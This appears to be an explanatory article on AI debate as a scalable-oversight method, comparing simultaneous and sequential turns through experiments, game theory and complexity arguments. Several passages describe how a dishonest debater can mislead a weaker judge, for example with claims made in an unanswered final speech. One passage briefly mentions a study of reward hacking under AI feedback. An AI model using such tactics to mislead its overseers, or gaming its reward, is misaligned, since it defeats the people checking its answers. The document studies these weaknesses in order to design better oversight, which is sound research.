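# Simultaneous and Sequential Turns in AI Debate

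## How simultaneous and sequential debates work

In AI debate, two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors.

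In a simultaneous debate, the two debaters write each round without seeing what the other is writing, while in a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech and then replies. The format determines what each debater knows while writing and whose final speech goes unanswered.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
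2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge's verdict is the reward in training. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

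Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If Alice says something false, Bob can win by showing the judge the flaw, so a model trained by self-play, against copies of itself, should learn that false claims lose. The judge only has to recognise the flaw once an opponent has pointed it out. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game and see who has the higher score. They also give an argument from complexity theory, based on alternating moves, about what a limited judge could decide in principle. They acknowledge that whether the claim holds for real judges is an empirical question.

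The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at first the judge would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand. The debate follows a single line of objections until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, without listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

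Most later experiments change step 2 by having the experimenter assign the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. They then measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison format called consultancy, which removes the opponent to show what the opponent contributes. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. The researchers doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge received as much argument per round as in a debate.

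Consultancy is meant as a pessimistic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this method rewards answers that merely sound true. With human debaters and judges, Michael and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy at 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy.

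Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat consultancy on every type of task. They note that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer in half the sessions. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed otherwise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while model judges mostly showed no comparable gain.

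### Simultaneous turns, sequential turns and the blind opening

A round is one speech from each debater. With simultaneous turns, each debater has read only the speeches from earlier rounds when writing. With sequential turns, the second debater also reads the first debater's speech from the current round. Kenton and colleagues define the two settings this way.

Turns are simultaneous when neither debater sees the other's speech for that round before writing their own. A program may generate Alice's speech an hour before Bob's, as long as Bob's prompt leaves hers out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used simultaneous turns in all three rounds of their debates. Carro and colleagues also used simultaneous turns, because of earlier evidence that sequential turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker. *When Two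 LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses them too, but to avoid an advantage for the first speaker.

Michael and colleagues used a mixed format, the blind opening, in which each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns in that order until the judge chose to stop. The judge saw neither speech in a round until both debaters had submitted, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which one was dishonest. A judge may therefore receive two speeches at once even though one debater wrote in reply to the other.

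Researchers who study group discussions among models call simultaneous turns "synchronous" and sequential turns "round-robin", as in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025).

The table below shows a three-round debate between Alice and Bob, with Alice going first when the format has an order. A1 is Alice's first speech, B1 is Bob's first, and so on. Each cell lists the speeches the debater can see while writing.

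| Speech being written | Simultaneous turns | Sequential turns | Blind opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | none | none | none |
| B1 | none | A1 | none |
| A2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| B2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1, A2 |
| A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| B3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 |

Alice's rows are identical across all three formats, so switching from simultaneous to sequential turns takes no information away from her. It gives Bob one more speech to read in every round, and Alice has to write knowing that he will read hers.

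In a sequential debate of *n* rounds, Alice has read *n* − 1 of Bob's speeches when she writes her last one, and Bob has read *n* of hers when he writes his. In a simultaneous debate, both have read *n* − 1. The gap is always one speech, so it is proportionally largest in short debates. When *n* = 1, a simultaneous debate is a pair of independent essays, while a sequential debate is a case followed by a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues used one-round simultaneous debates to rank debaters by persuasiveness, so their ranking reflects skill at opening a case and gives little evidence of skill at answering one.

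The blind opening puts the debaters on equal terms only in the first round, when Bob can't shape his statement around Alice's. From the second round on, he reads everything she has written, and he ends in the same position as in a fully sequential debate.

### The last word

Bob has the last word in a three-round sequential debate. He can use his final speech, B3, to attack anything in A3, but Alice cannot reply to B3. Kenton and colleagues therefore suspected that sequential turns might favour Bob.

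Simultaneous turns make the two debaters' positions equal, but they leave two speeches unanswered, where a sequential debate leaves one. The debaters write their final speeches, A3 and B3, without seeing each other's, and neither gets another turn. Either debater can save a new claim for the last round, or misdescribe the opponent's case there, and the opponent will have no chance to respond.

If a coin toss decides who speaks second in sequential debates, the dishonest debater gets an unanswered final speech in half of them, and in every simultaneous debate. The same is true of the honest debater, so the arrangement is fair to both. But the argument for debate is that lies are easy to refute, and a debater needs a turn in which to refute them. Simultaneous turns therefore treat the debaters equally but reduce scrutiny of their final speeches. How much this matters depends on what debaters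 do with their last speech and how far the judge discounts claims made too late for a reply.

The debater who speaks second also need not have the last word. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two sequential formats, AB and ABA. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater.) In AB, Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model judges. In ABA, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge decides. The rebuttal gives Alice the last word, although Bob still speaks second and reads her solution before writing his critique.

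### Answers, speaking order and reading order

Three design choices tend to run together when people describe a debate as simultaneous or sequential. They can vary separately.

One difference between debate designs is whether the debaters commit to their answers at the same time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model in which both debaters choose answers simultaneously and then alternate arguments. It lists as an extension the case in which one debater sees the opponent's answer before choosing. The vacation example from Irving and colleagues comes close to that extension. They reason that if Alice names a second-rate destination, Bob will name a better one and win, which works only if Bob hears her answer first.

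*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reverses Kovařík and Carey's arrangement by making the answering stage sequential and the arguing stage simultaneous. A proposer generates a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. They then give two rounds of speeches, and neither sees the other's speech for the current round. The debate as a whole is therefore neither purely simultaneous nor purely sequential. In debates where the experimenter assigns the answers, these terms apply only to the arguing stage.

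The second choice is speaking order (compared in the table above), which determines when each debater writes and therefore what they have read by then.

Reading order is the order in which the speeches appear in the judge's transcript. It matters because judges can have a position bias, a tendency to favour a side because of its place in the transcript. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right in 63% of debates when the true side spoke first and in 41% when it spoke second. With simultaneous turns, a gap like that can only come from the judge, since both debaters wrote with the same information. With sequential turns, it could also come from the second debater having read the first one's speech.

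A simultaneous transcript lets an experimenter tell these apart. Within any round, neither speech refers to the other, because each debater writes without seeing the other's speech. The experimenter can therefore put Alice's speech before or after Bob's, and the debate makes equal sense. Khan and colleagues had their model judges evaluate every debate twice, once with the original transcript and once with the debaters swapped. They also showed each debater a version with that debater's own arguments first.

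The order of speeches in a sequential transcript can't be swapped. If Bob's reply in the vacation debate appeared above Alice's objection, the judge would read that expedited passports take two weeks before anyone had mentioned a passport, and then read a complaint about passports that seems to ignore what Bob just said. Bob would look confused, or Alice evasive, for reasons unrelated to the merits of their arguments. In a blind-opening debate, only the first-round speeches can be swapped.

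With sequential turns, an experimenter can run a second debate in which the debaters swap places. This balances a set of debates as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of reading order, because the debaters in the second debate have read different things and give new speeches. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also generated new debates when they tested both orders, whereas Khan and colleagues re-presented the old ones, so the two tests differ slightly, although both papers describe them as checks on positional bias.

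Kenton and colleagues always put Alice's speech before Bob's in their transcripts, whichever turn format they used. Their comparison of the two formats therefore changes what Bob has read but not the order in which the speeches appear.

### What the 2018 proposal says about turns

The original proposal allows for both sequential and simultaneous turns. Step 3 of the game has the debaters "take turns making statements", so readers often take it to be sequential. But according to a footnote, the paper refers to Nash equilibria, situations in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, partly because it later considers versions with simultaneous turns.

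Those versions appear in a section on refinements. Debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Self-play evens out ability, because both sides can run on the same network weights, but it does not remove the effects of turn order. Irving and colleagues warn that the difference between first and second player "could produce a significant first mover advantage or disadvantage". They do not predict which, but they say the effect would be measurable and offer remedies.

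With simultaneous moves, both debaters make a statement at each step that depends only on the statements of earlier steps. This makes the game symmetric, but Irving and colleagues expect that it may be noisier or harder to learn. Another option is to hold two debates on the same question, with each debater going first once, and ask the judge who did better overall. This doubles what the judge has to read. The last option borrows from Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points, known as komi, to offset the advantage of moving first. A judge could add a similar handicap to one side's score. This requires graded scores instead of just a verdict, and Irving and colleagues admit it is unclear how to ask a person for such scores, though a judge whose verdicts are noisy enough might work instead.

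The paper also measures the asymmetry in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two game-playing programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, to an image classifier that acted as judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. In one version the liar had to name the false digit in advance, while in the other it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

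| Honest player's win rate | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar not committed | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 pixels, liar committed | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar not committed | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, liar committed | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving second helped in every case. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can use any strategy that would win for the first player by ignoring the opponent's latest move. The benefit was 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could adapt its story, but only about 3 points when it had to commit to an answer. Reading order could not have caused the benefit, because the judge saw all the revealed pixels at once.

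## What game theory says about speaking last

Moving second helped the honest player in every version of the digit game that Irving and colleagues ran. Kovařík and Carey explain this with a model in which speaking second never leaves a debater worse off than speaking first, provided the debaters argue perfectly and the judge has no position bias. The model also gives the size of the advantage, which depends on the question and is sometimes zero.

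### The feature debate

This model represents the world as a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on them. In the vacation debate, one feature might be how long an expedited passport takes, and the question might be how much the judge would enjoy Bali. Both debaters know the value of every feature, but the judge knows only how likely each combination of values is.

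The debaters simultaneously give answers between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides who argues first. They then take turns revealing the true value of one unrevealed feature at a time, until each has made *N* statements. The judge's final belief is the average value of the quantity, given the revealed features. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from that belief minus their own distance, so the game is zero-sum.

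The judge starts from the correct prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. But the judge treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, although a debater trying to win picked each one. Kovařík and Carey also rule out lies, reasoning that making a false claim is a losing move if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then test it.

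### Why the second speaker never does worse

Suppose one debater, High, wants the judge's final belief to be as high as possible, and the other, Low, wants it to be as low as possible. If High opens a one-round debate, Low picks the reply that lowers the belief most, so High chooses the opening that leaves the belief highest after Low's best reply. The resulting belief is the max-min. If Low opens, High picks the reply that raises the belief most, so Low chooses the opening that leaves the belief lowest after High's best reply. The resulting belief is the min-max.

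The max-min never exceeds the min-max because, as in the digit game, the second speaker can always ignore the opponent's latest move and play as if first. When High speaks second, the belief ends at least as high as the max-min, and High may raise it further by using Low's opening. In a longer debate, the second speaker can choose in every round whether to use or ignore the opponent's latest move.

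In any given world, the judge's belief ends at one of two values, depending on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey prove in Lemma 8 that when a coin toss decides the order, the best answers are exactly those in the interval between these two values. A debater who speaks last and whose answer is inside the interval can push the belief as far as that answer or beyond it, and so earns the full distance between the two debaters' answers. If the answer is outside the interval, the debater can't push the belief that far even when speaking last. Two debaters who both answer inside the interval break even on average, while a debater who answers outside it loses to one who answers inside.

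The last-mover advantage follows (their Corollary 11). Once both debaters have given answers inside the interval, the one who argues second gains the distance between the two answers from the one who argues first. The advantage can therefore be as large as the interval.

If everyone knows in advance who will argue second, the debaters choose their answers differently. The second speaker benefits from disagreement and picks either end of the interval with equal probability. The first speaker wants to stay close to the second speaker's answer and gives answers that average to the midpoint.

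### A question with two relevant features

A small example shows the size of the effect. We calculated the numbers ourselves, but the question is a smaller version of one that Kovařík and Carey use.

Two binary features each have a 0.1 prior probability of being 1, and both are actually 1. The question is whether exactly one of them is 1, so the true answer is no. One debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no". Each makes one statement revealing a feature, and can pass by revealing an irrelevant one.

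If neither relevant feature is revealed, the judge's belief in "yes" is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Revealing one feature raises it to 0.90, because the answer is then "yes" if the other feature is 0, which has probability 0.9. Revealing both drops it to 0. The table gives the judge's final belief in "yes" for every pair of statements.

| | "No" side reveals feature 1 | "No" side reveals feature 2 | "No" side passes |
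|---|---|---|---|
| **"Yes" side reveals feature 1** | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **"Yes" side reveals feature 2** | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **"Yes" side passes** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

In sequential turns, if the "yes" side goes first and reveals a feature, the "no" side reveals the other one and the belief falls to 0. The "yes" side therefore passes, the "no" side passes too, and the belief stays at 0.18. If the "yes" side goes last, the belief ends at 0.90 whatever the "no" side does. If the "no" side passes, the "yes" side reveals one feature, and if the "no" side reveals one, the "yes" side passes.

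A judge who picks whichever answer looks more likely is therefore right when the honest side speaks last and wrong when it speaks first. If the order is random, the judge is wrong 50% of the time. If the debaters were free to choose their answers, any answer from 0.18 to 0.90 would be optimal. The true answer, 0, is outside that interval, so two perfect debaters would never give it.

Kovařík and Carey describe longer questions of the same kind, which ask whether an odd or even number of features are 1. As long as the judge expects each feature to be 0, every new 1 flips the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. The last speaker decides where the judge's belief ends up. In the extreme case, the interval covers all possible answers.

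They also prove that the problem disappears when the number of rounds is at least the number of features that matter, because either debater can then reveal everything alone and the interval shrinks to the truth. With two statements each, the "no" side in this example would reveal both features and win, whether the debaters spoke in either order or simultaneously.

### Guessing in a simultaneous debate

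A sequential debate between fully informed debaters resembles chess. Each debater sees everything that has happened, so perfect players can work backwards from the last statement to find a single best move at each point. Game theorists call this a pure strategy. Simultaneous turns can require a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with particular probabilities, as in rock-paper-scissors.

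Suppose the answers in the two-feature question stay fixed at "yes" and "no", the debaters make their single statements at the same time, and a feature named by both counts only once. If both pass, the "yes" side would do better by naming a feature. If it names feature 1, the "no" side wants to name feature 2. The "yes" side would then rather have named feature 2 as well, and the "no" side would then want feature 1. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so an equilibrium requires a mixed strategy.

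To find the stable mixture, let the "yes" side name each relevant feature with probability *p*. If the "no" side names a relevant feature, the belief falls to 0 only when the "yes" side names the other one, so the expected belief is 0.90 × (1 − *p*). If the "no" side passes, the expected belief is 0.90 × 2*p* + 0.18 × (1 − 2*p*). The "yes" side has to make these equal, since otherwise the "no" side could exploit the difference, and they are equal when *p* = 4/13. Each side names each relevant feature with probability 4/13 and passes with probability 5/13. (The table is symmetric, so the same mixture works for both.)

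The expected belief in "yes" is then about 0.62. The judge gets the right answer only if the debaters name different features or both pass, which happens in 57 cases out of 169. The judge is therefore wrong about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for sequential turns in random order. If the debaters care only about the verdict and not the judge's confidence, they choose among the three options with equal probability, and the judge is wrong two times in three.

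The judge does worse with simultaneous turns, even though they treat the two debaters identically. The judge's belief falls to 0 only when the two sides name different features, so the honest side has to guess which feature its opponent will leave out. Six of the nine cells in the table favour "yes".

This result holds for one world, which we chose as a difficult case. Both features are 1 only 1% of the time, and in the other worlds the judge reaches the right verdict in either format. A slightly different question also reverses the ranking of the formats. The new question is whether an odd number of three such features are 1. When all three are 1, the correct answer is yes, and the judge leans towards "yes" if the debate has revealed exactly one of them. The error rate, calculated the same way, is then about 40% with simultaneous turns and still 50% with sequential turns in random order.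 Guessing makes some outcomes more common than others, and whether those outcomes favour the honest side depends on the question, so a fair format may or may not be accurate.

Irving and colleagues expected simultaneous debates to be noisier, and mixed strategies could be one reason. When the best strategy involves choosing randomly among arguments, the same two debaters can argue the same question perfectly twice and get opposite verdicts.

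### Evidence that adds up

Speaking second helps in the two-feature question because the best statement depends on what the opponent has revealed. Kovařík and Carey also study questions where it doesn't help. In these questions, each feature is a separate piece of evidence about a hidden fact, like survey answers from unconnected respondents.

For evidence of this kind, Bayes' rule becomes addition. Each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, a log-odds of 0. The strongest argument for "yes" multiplies the odds by four, and the strongest argument for "no" halves them. In base-2 logarithms, these arguments add +2 and −1. The total is +1 whoever goes first, so the judge ends at odds of 2 to 1, or a probability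 of about 67%.

Each debater's best plan is to use their strongest arguments, and hearing the opponent first doesn't change which arguments are strongest. The max-min equals the min-max, so the interval shrinks to a point and there is only one optimal answer (Corollary 12). Simultaneous turns give the same result, and neither debater gains by randomising.

Real arguments fall somewhere in between. The pros and cons of a car are nearly independent, whereas a rebuttal has force only because of the claim it rebuts. Debate is meant to work through rebuttal, so its designers care most about the cases where move order matters.

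### Reversing the order as a test

Kovařík and Carey treat the last-mover advantage as a diagnostic. If reversing the order of argument significantly changes the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Both ends of the interval are optimal answers, so perfect debaters might give either one. At least one end must differ from the truth by half the interval's width or more. In the two-feature example, the interval is 0.72 wide, so some optimal answer is off by at least 0.36. The truth in that example is 0, and the worst optimal answer is off by 0.90.

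A small effect of speaking order reveals much less about the size of the judge's error, as examples in the same paper show. Suppose that the answer is "yes" only if *N* + 1 features all have one exact value that the judge considers vanishingly unlikely, and that they all do. In a debate of *N* rounds, the honest side can't reveal them all, and its opponent talks about other things. The judge ends up certain of the wrong answer whoever speaks last, so the order has no effect even though the error is as large as it can be.

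A debate over independent evidence can also reach the wrong verdict without any order effect. Suppose the "yes" side in the log-odds example has one argument worth +2 and the "no" side has three worth −1 each. A one-round debate, in which each side gives one argument, ends at +1 and favours "yes" whichever side speaks first. The full evidence adds up to −1 and favours "no". So a large order effect is a good reason to distrust a debate, but its absence is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

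The diagnostic also depends on the model's assumptions. The ban on lying is probably the weakest of these, because no opponent can expose a lie in the final speech. Kovařík and Carey similarly observe that a debater who knows no reply is coming can get away with bolder claims. The model therefore probably understates the advantage of speaking last.

An unanswered statement can mislead the judge even if it is true. In one of their examples, the dishonest side can reveal an unlikely-sounding problem that destroys the honest side's case until somebody reveals an equally unlikely fix. The honest side wastes its next turn on the fix if the problem comes up mid-debate, and the judge never hears the fix if the problem comes up in the last turn. With simultaneous turns, the honest side would have to guess the problem and supply the fix in advance.

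Optimal play is another strong assumption. A debater that doesn't plan ahead may fail to take advantage of speaking last, in which case reversing the order would have little effect, even on a question where perfect debaters would gain a lot from the last turn. A stronger debater may also win from the worse position. The order effects that researchers have measured in language models therefore depend on the particular debaters as well as the question.

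The judge's naivety also matters. Suppose the "yes" side opens the two-feature debate by passing. If exactly one feature were 1, that side would have revealed it, so the pass shows that the answer is no. The judge in the model misses this because it doesn't consider why debaters choose their statements.

The model's judge responds only to which features have been revealed, regardless of their order. Kovařík and Carey remark in a footnote that realistic debates might favour the first speaker because of framing and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first thing one hears). These biases could cancel out the last speaker's advantage, in which case the reversal test would find no effect even though both were present. To separate the two, an experimenter needs to measure position bias on its own, for example by swapping the speeches in a simultaneous transcript.

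### When the judge commits to a rule

In a feature debate, the last word helps a debater exploit a naive judge. Economists have studied judges who instead choose a rule for reaching a verdict that gets as many cases right as possible, and announce it before the debate begins. Having one debater speak second can then help the judge.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, compare the formats directly. A listener must choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects each support one outcome or the other, giving 32 possible states, and the correct outcome is the one that most aspects support. Two debaters know the state, and each can only cite aspects that actually support their own side. The listener has time for two arguments in total. For each format, Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes.

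| Format | Fewest mistakes over 32 states |
|---|---|
| Sequential, one argument each | 3 |
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 |
| Simultaneous, one argument each | 5 |

Under the best sequential rule, only certain replies by the second debater count. If the first debater opens with aspect 1, the second must reply with aspect 2. The reply to aspect 3 must be aspect 4, and the reply to aspect 2 must be aspect 3 or 5. If the second debater can't produce a required aspect, the listener infers that it supports the first debater. The listener can therefore learn about more than two aspects from two arguments.

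A rule for simultaneous debates can be just as elaborate, but the second debater has to name an aspect without knowing which one the rule requires. Under the best rule, the five aspects sit in a circle, and debater 2 wins by naming a neighbour of the aspect debater 1 names. Suppose aspects 2 and 3 support debater 1 and the rest support debater 2, who ought to win. Debater 2 needs aspect 1 if debater 1 names aspect 2, and aspect 4 if debater 1 names aspect 3. Both have to guess, so the verdict is effectively a coin toss. The same happens in ten of the 32 states, which accounts for all five expected mistakes. With sequential turns, debater 2 hears debater 1's choice before answering, and so wins in the example above.

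The margin is two states out of 32, in an example that Glazer and Rubinstein say is not meant as a general theory of debate. The best sequential rule is also odd for a person to follow. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a debate about five cities, some in the Far East and the rest elsewhere, in which debaters must answer a city with another from the same group. The best sequential rule that uses only those two categories leads to seven mistakes, more than a single speaker would cause.

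Their informal surveys suggest that people treat replies somewhat like this. They asked 58 students how to counter an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesday. Reports for Wednesday and Thursday both favoured the other channel, and about 69% of the students thought Wednesday's made the better reply, though the two contain equally good information. Perhaps replying with Thursday's report looks like an admission that Wednesday's favoured the first channel.

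A different set of moves removes the mistakes entirely. Debater 1 lists three aspects and claims, without proof, that all are favourable. Debater 2 wins by showing that one is not. If debater 1 has a majority, three favourable aspects exist. Otherwise, any list of three contains at least one false claim. This applies the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell, and it depends on debater 2 hearing the list before replying.

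Other models favor simultaneous turns. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies senders with opposed interests who choose what information to reveal to a receiver. If every equilibrium of the sequential game reveals the whole truth under some speaking order, then every equilibrium of the simultaneous game does too. In some cases, though, simultaneous senders always reveal everything, while every sequential order has an equilibrium in which senders hold something back. Simultaneous play is therefore at least as informative when the standard is whether full disclosure is guaranteed. Glazer and Rubinstein use a different standard, counting mistakes when there isn't time to disclose everything.

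*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a judge can learn from simultaneous moves alone. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have mostly coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists who favour opposite policies each submit four historical cases, which the politician can check. Both can find four, so the politician learns nothing from the number of cases. But if one economist has 32 cases to choose from and the other has 8, the politician can reward an arbitrary property, such as a country name with seven letters. The economist with more cases is more likely to have one that fits.

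With a well-chosen rule, the politician picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. That figure assumes that each economist knows which cases the other could have cited. The rule also has to specify a winner for every pair of submissions, which takes a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. If the economists don't know each other's options, the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible submissions and favour the higher-ranked one. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked option available and doesn't need to randomise. But the error falls more slowly with this rule, roughly in proportion to how many more options the right side has.

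Heckett and Conitzer also prove that for some debates, the best possible rule makes the debaters randomise, and every rule that leads them to pure strategies does worse. Mixed strategies therefore aren't a defect in themselves, although they make the judge less accurate in the two-feature example. The result doesn't settle which format is better, because the framework uses simultaneous moves only for convenience. One can rewrite a debate of many rounds as a single simultaneous choice, in which each debater picks a complete plan for what to say in every situation.

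### Committing to answers and strategies

Order can also matter before the speeches begin, if one debater commits to an answer or to a whole strategy first.

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, considers debaters who choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If they disagree, they present evidence to a judge who, as in the feature debate, ignores how they selected it. All debaters who gave the winning answer share the reward. When the truth is slightly easier to support, two debaters who would mildly prefer the judge to be wrong still answer truthfully, because if the first gave the false answer, the second could give the true one and take the whole reward.

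With three debaters under the same assumptions, all of them give the false answer. The side with more debaters now wins, so the outcome depends on the debaters' mild preference for the judge to be wrong rather than on the truth's small advantage. If the truth is instead slightly harder to support and the debaters mildly prefer the judge to be right, two debaters answer falsely and three answer truthfully. These results are weak grounds for choosing a format because small changes in the assumptions reverse them. They do show that letting the second debater hear the first one's answer helps only when the truth is the easier side to argue.

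Su and Subramanian (2022), in *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders*, study two senders who commit in turn to signaling policies. They find that the order of commitment changes the payoffs if the senders would sometimes gain by working together to persuade the receiver and the one who signals second can use an early commitment as a credible threat. Debaters in a zero-sum game never gain by working together, so this order effect should be absent from standard AI debate. It could appear if the rewards let both debaters do well at once, which is also when Kovařík and Carey expect collusion.

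In training, a strategy is a model's learned behaviour, and some guarantees depend on whose behaviour is fixed first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each of these is to be true. The paper proves that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits what she can gain from wrong answers and needs not much more computation than hers. But the proof constructs Bob's strategy through repeated play against Alice, which only works once her strategy is fixed. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds as well as possible. Leading doesn't stop Alice from winning honestly, because under the protocol's assumptions an honest prover wins against any Bob.

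*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence with a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other does. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some conclusion, and she lists two-thirds of the field's papers as supporting it. If at most half actually support it, at least one-sixth of all the papers are wrongly listed. Bob can pick a paper at random from Alice's list and have at least a one in four chance of catching a false entry, without knowing anything about how she chooses her lies.

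Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are also much easier to reach in training than Stackelberg equilibria. Neither debater has to adapt to the other's finished strategy, so it no longer matters who commits first. The speeches still have to be sequential, because Bob has to see the list before he can pick a paper from it.

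## Why theoretical protocols use alternating moves

Most proofs about debate work like the example above. One debater makes a claim, and the other uses it to decide where to attack.

### From "there is an x" to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues measure the power of debate by asking which yes-or-no questions a judge could settle if both debaters argued perfectly. Their judge is a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

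The judge working alone can settle only questions that a fast algorithm can answer, a class that complexity theorists call P. If Alice can make one statement, *x*, the judge can also settle questions in the larger class NP, which have the form "is there an *x* that passes this check?" For example, if the question is whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes, Alice finds the timetable and the judge only has to check it.

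Adding a reply from Bob, *y*, extends this to "is there an *x* such that for every *y* the check passes?" In the vacation debate, the question might be whether the judge likes some destination at least as much as every alternative. If Alice names the best one, Bob has no winning reply.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect debaters can settle it by playing the game in front of the judge. Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies because they don't expect machine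 learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

Even if for every speech there is an argument that beats it, there may be no single argument that beats every speech. A debater who replies needs only an argument that beats the speech the opponent has just given, but one who writes at the same time as the opponent needs an argument that beats every speech the opponent might give.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the alternation argument with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some very large number, but the example also works with small numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her total is wrong, so at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong too. Bob knows there are only two primes from 9 to 16, so he challenges that count. Alice then has to split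 that range in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, and then tests whether a single number, 15, is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had claimed six primes, she could have given the true count at every step, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a million takes 20 steps.

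Now suppose Bob has to choose a half before hearing Alice's split. If Alice hears his choice first, she puts the extra prime in the other half and always wins. If they move simultaneously, both have to guess. Ten of the numbers from 1 to 16 aren't prime, and Alice can pick one of them at random to pass off as a prime. Bob catches her only if his four choices lead to that number, so his chance of winning is 1 in 10. For the primes up to a million, it would be about 1 in 920,000.

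Bob can still respond to Alice's split if the simultaneous debate has more rounds. He leaves his first speech blank, reads her split, and chooses one of the halves in the second round, while Alice leaves her speech blank. The debate then takes eight rounds instead of four. Alice can shorten it by splitting both halves while Bob is choosing between them. Bob is then always one round behind, and the debate takes five rounds, but Alice has to write nearly twice as much.

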